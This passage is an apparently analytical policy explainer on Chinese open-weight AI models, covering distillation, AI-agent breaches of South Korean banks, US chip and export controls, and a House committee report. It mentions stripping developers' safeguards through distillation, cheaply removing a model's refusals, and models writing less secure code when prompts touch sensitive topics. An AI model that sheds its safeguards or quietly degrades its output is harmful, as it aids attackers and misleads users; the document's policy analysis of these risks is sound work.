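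The advisory covers how Chinese companies build models, not how people use them afterwards. But if it's right, some of a closed model's abilities can end up in weights that anyone can download, possibly without the original developer's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, went further in an April memo, saying that distillation lets the companies "deliberately strip security protocols", according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

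For Qwen, the agencies list skills such as software engineering and customer-service dialogue. They don't list hacking, although a model that writes better code will probably also be better at exploiting flaws in code. The advisory also contains mistakes. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. These mistakes don't refute the general charge, but the advisory's details may not be reliable.

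### The South Korean bank breaches

In autumn 2026, hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. According to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026), the breaches are the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

The American security company CrowdStrike linked an unidentified attacker to several of the breaches and had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek's v4.1-flash model, as well as GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike did not name Qwen. The attacker ran the models through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and also used a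 Chinese open-source program for testing network security.

The case shows that criminals use Chinese models, but it's weaker evidence for the proliferation argument. DeepSeek and Z.ai also offer their models as hosted services. If the attacker used these services, the companies could have seen the requests and closed the accounts. The reported findings don't show whether the attacker did so or ran private copies.

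Price may have mattered as much as openness. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. An attacker who wants to try many targets might prefer the cheapest model even if nobody could download it.

Later in October, CrowdStrike (2026) reported another case, in which a group it calls VAPOR PANDA used DeepSeek and a second commercial language model in a global espionage campaign.

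### What attackers would use instead

If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, attackers would turn to other models. Most people who build on Qwen could switch with little trouble, since small models are easy to replace. About 41% of the uncensored repositories that Garcia and colleagues found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Meta, Google and Mistral all offer open models of about that size.

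Replacing the most capable Chinese models would take longer. By Raschka's measure, China's best open model was about twelve weeks ahead of America's in early December 2026. At that gap, an attacker who could use only American open models would have to wait roughly three months for the same ability. The delay could be longer, because most large American open models build on Chinese ones. The delay for hacking ability could also be different, because Raschka measured general ability.

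Attackers can also use closed models, which are better at hacking. The developers can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but they don't catch everyone, and Grok was among the models used against the Korean banks. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

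Even so, a three-month delay would be useful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Chinese releases shorten that time. This mostly harms organisations that are slow to install updates, because a fix does little for them until they install it.

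## Can export controls or bans limit models that anyone can download?

Export controls can slow the training of new models, but they can't recall weights that a lab has already published. A ban on Chinese models would mostly change what law-abiding American companies use, and would do much less to stop attackers. The United States could aim at four different things, and its law reaches some of them much better than others:

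| Target | What US rules cover | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips going to Chinese companies | Sales of advanced chips and, since November 2026, many sales to data centres that rent such chips to Chinese companies | Chips that China buys lawfully, smuggles or already has |
| American weights going abroad | Closed models, as Anthropic found in June 2026 | Weights that the developer has published |
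| Chinese weights coming in | No general ban | Almost everything |
| Use of Chinese models in America | DeepSeek technology in federal civilian agencies | Private companies |

### Why published weights escape export rules

American export rules don't apply to "published" unclassified technology or software. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as technology or software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Weights on a public hub under the Apache 2.0 licence easily fit that definition, so an American lab that releases a model this way needs no export licence for later downloads, even from China.

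*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says every open-weight model, including Qwen, qualifies automatically. That is probably right for the Apache-licensed Qwen models, but less certain for models whose licences limit who may pass them on.

The Biden administration kept this exemption when it tried to control weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule also controlled the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The control started at models trained with 10^26 computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It exempted all open-weight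 models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

Under the second exemption, Chinese labs could have loosened the control on American companies, because each time a lab anywhere published a stronger model, closed models below that level would have become free to export. The rule also reached some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, but a foreign lab could have escaped it by publishing them. Exempting published weights makes sense, though it sounds perverse, because a licence requirement for a file that anyone can download would achieve very little.

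The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Commerce Department can still restrict closed models. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order could work because Anthropic had kept the weights and could cut off its users.

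Nobody could restrict Z.ai's GLM models in the same way. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that an American developer tested the newest one in September and found that it could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Restrictions on closed American models can therefore give defenders some extra months, but they can't stop an ability from spreading once an open model has it too.

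### Chip controls and the November rule

Chip controls act at an earlier stage. A lab that can't train a model can't publish it either.

The controls have tightened unevenly since they began in October 2022. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications from China case by case, under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May it confirmed that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries, wherever they are based, need a licence, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. On that reading, Alibaba could not avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

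Chinese companies could still rent access to restricted chips over the internet if the chips stayed outside China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sold Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

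BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026:

- **Renting:** A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- **Threshold:** "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 such chips. BIS counts linked data centres together.
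- **Existing customers:** Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- **Diversion:** Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though some American-owned buyers are exempt.

CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's aim of making it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The rule should matter most for the largest models, such as Kimi and the biggest Qwen releases, because fine-tuning a small Qwen model takes far fewer than 760 chips. A Chinese lab might also try to rent chips from several unconnected data centres and stay under the limit at each, although large training runs work much better on chips in one place.

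Chip controls may also have encouraged the open releases that now worry Congress. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports open weights partly because chips are scarce. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point in Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. He argues that China's leaders promote dependence on open models because China is weaker at the frontier. If they are right, tighter controls could make Chinese labs more eager to publish, even if their models are weaker.

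The chip shortage can't be the whole explanation, though. The Chinese government was praising open-source AI in 2017, five years before the first controls. Baidu faced the same controls as Alibaba but kept its models closed until 2025, while Meta published Llama without facing a shortage. Alibaba would probably have had good commercial reasons to give Qwen away even without the shortage.

It's also hard to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese labs, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best closed ones, which might suggest that the controls have barely worked. Enforcement has also been leaky. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* says that China lawfully buys large numbers of advanced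 AI chips and smuggles in others. The committee still thinks that America and its allies hold key chokepoints.

### Chinese models in America

American companies are not prohibited from using Chinese model weights, according to a July 2026 news report reposted on Slashdot. The report also says that Coinbase's chief executive was among those promoting Chinese models to cut costs.

Lawmakers and officials seeking to act against a Chinese developer often turn to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to export to. The list doesn't restrict what Americans download from those organisations. Z.ai, which is listed under its older name, Zhipu, still published GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face. Listing Alibaba would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but wouldn't by itself remove Qwen from an American website. Press summaries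 of the House committees' November report by Bot Mutiny and IANS discuss Alibaba's models but don't mention the company being on any US government list, which is only weak evidence that it isn't on one.

The government has gone further with its own computers. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek technology off the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). An agency can easily block DeepSeek's app, but finding a DeepSeek model inside a product that a contractor sells under another name is harder. The order also doesn't cover Qwen.

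The White House's voluntary system for reviewing advanced AI models excludes open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The article suggests that the administration may want to encourage more American open models.

### The House report

The most detailed case for restrictions is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a classified annex. Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the report on 20 November 2026.

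The committees began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes the letter to Airbnb, which cited the company's public remark that Qwen was "fast and cheap". In July the committees added DoorDash, the food delivery company. All three companies provided documents and briefings. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and met privately with agencies, companies and academics. They call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the report doesn't show how common such use is.

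Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The committees accept that running the models in America greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

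DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had tried out or downloaded the models of six or more Chinese labs. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

**Anysphere** built Composer 2, its main model, on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the original.

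Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models, and a ban on payments to Alibaba would not have affected Airbnb's use of Qwen.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) lists the report's other evidence. Chinese models had 41% of downloads on the leading hub over the previous year. Researchers found that some of them wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost only about $4,400. Running a model on an American server would not prevent it from writing insecure code, which matters for the argument about use.

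The report also cites Chinese military tenders, including one in July for a cyber training facility that had to use DeepSeek. The tenders show that the Chinese army uses these models, but they don't show that Airbnb's use of Qwen helps the army.

The committees' discussion of distillation relies heavily on the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. They say that Chinese developers collected answers from American models using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The committees conclude that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on these methods. Supporting that conclusion would require an estimate of how good the models would have been without distillation, as well as proof that it took place. The committees also complain that American companies reportedly earn about $500 million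 a year by selling labelled training data to Chinese labs.

Beijing's defenders dispute the inquiry's motive more than its facts. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven and warn of higher costs for American companies and consumers.

The report's 12 recommendations come under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. The main proposals include:

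- an American open-weight initiative, close to what the ATOM Project wanted;
- a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product;
- a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers;
- a bar on them in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure;
- systematic government testing of Chinese models.

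These proposals have not become law, and they stop well short of a general ban. Disclosure looks like the best of them. With it, Cursor's customers would have known what Composer 2 was built on, and the government would have much better evidence on whether stricter rules would do more good than harm. But a supplier may not know, or may not admit, which model it started from.

### Is Qwen another Huawei?

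The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

The comparison is accurate about timing, because companies adopt cheap technology before the government decides whether it is safe, and removing it gets more expensive the longer they use it. The chairmen add that because people can adapt and rename models, they are harder to trace than radios on a cell tower.

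The comparison with telecom equipment is weak in other ways. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever Alibaba or Beijing does next. It may lose access to better versions, and the chairmen note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Software is also usually easier to replace than equipment on thousands of towers. DoorDash's six-month estimate is the report's most alarming figure on dependence, but it applied to a single model.

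### Objections to a ban

DoorDash's answers also weaken the objection that a ban would disrupt American companies, since most of the disruption might be brief. The lasting effect would be on price and quality. The committees themselves say that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance, so a ban before that changes would push companies towards more expensive closed models or weaker open ones.

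A ban would also raise a free-speech problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It's unclear whether that reasoning covers model weights, which people neither write nor read. The government could cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. But the court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, and that argument is much weaker for a Qwen model running on an American server. Rules for federal agencies and contractors are easier to defend in court, because the government has more freedom to decide what it buys.

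Any ban, however narrow, would be hard to apply to models of mixed origin. For example, if an American company merges DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen3 with Llama and sells the result, it is unclear whether that model counts as Chinese. A strict definition would cover American products such as Cursor's Composer 2, while a loose one would let anyone avoid the ban by retraining Qwen a little and changing its name.

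### If Hugging Face had to remove Qwen

Suppose Congress ordered Hugging Face to take down Qwen while ModelScope kept hosting it. The US government hasn't tried this, so the analysis below relies on reasoning rather than evidence.

Alibaba's own pages would be taken down first. Programs that fetch Qwen from Hugging Face would fail until someone pointed them to another source. Companies with their own copies, probably including Airbnb, would be mostly unaffected unless the law also banned using the models.

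Next, Hugging Face would have to decide what to do about more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives. It could find the ones whose makers name Qwen as the base, but would miss many of the rest. The rule would therefore punish people who label their models honestly. It would also damage the Qwen ecosystem, because ModelScope hosts far fewer derivatives and many makers might never move theirs there.

The original Qwen models would still be easy to find after the ban, because ModelScope has an English version and the Apache 2.0 license lets anyone post copies on a server in Europe or Singapore. Large American companies would mostly obey the law, but a criminal would need only a few extra minutes to find a copy. The ban could therefore substantially reduce Qwen's commercial use in America, but would reduce misuse only slightly.

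It would also harm American security. Much of what researchers know about the spread of Chinese models comes from data that Hugging Face publishes, and the company can remove dangerous uploads. If developers moved to ModelScope, Alibaba would have the download records and Chinese law would govern the site. The US government would know less about where Qwen goes and have less influence over the hub that distributes it.

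Beijing could do more than Washington to limit future releases, because it can order Chinese labs not to publish their models. In July, Chinese officials discussed options that included keeping the most capable models in China. That would stop new weights from reaching American companies and attackers, unless someone leaked them.
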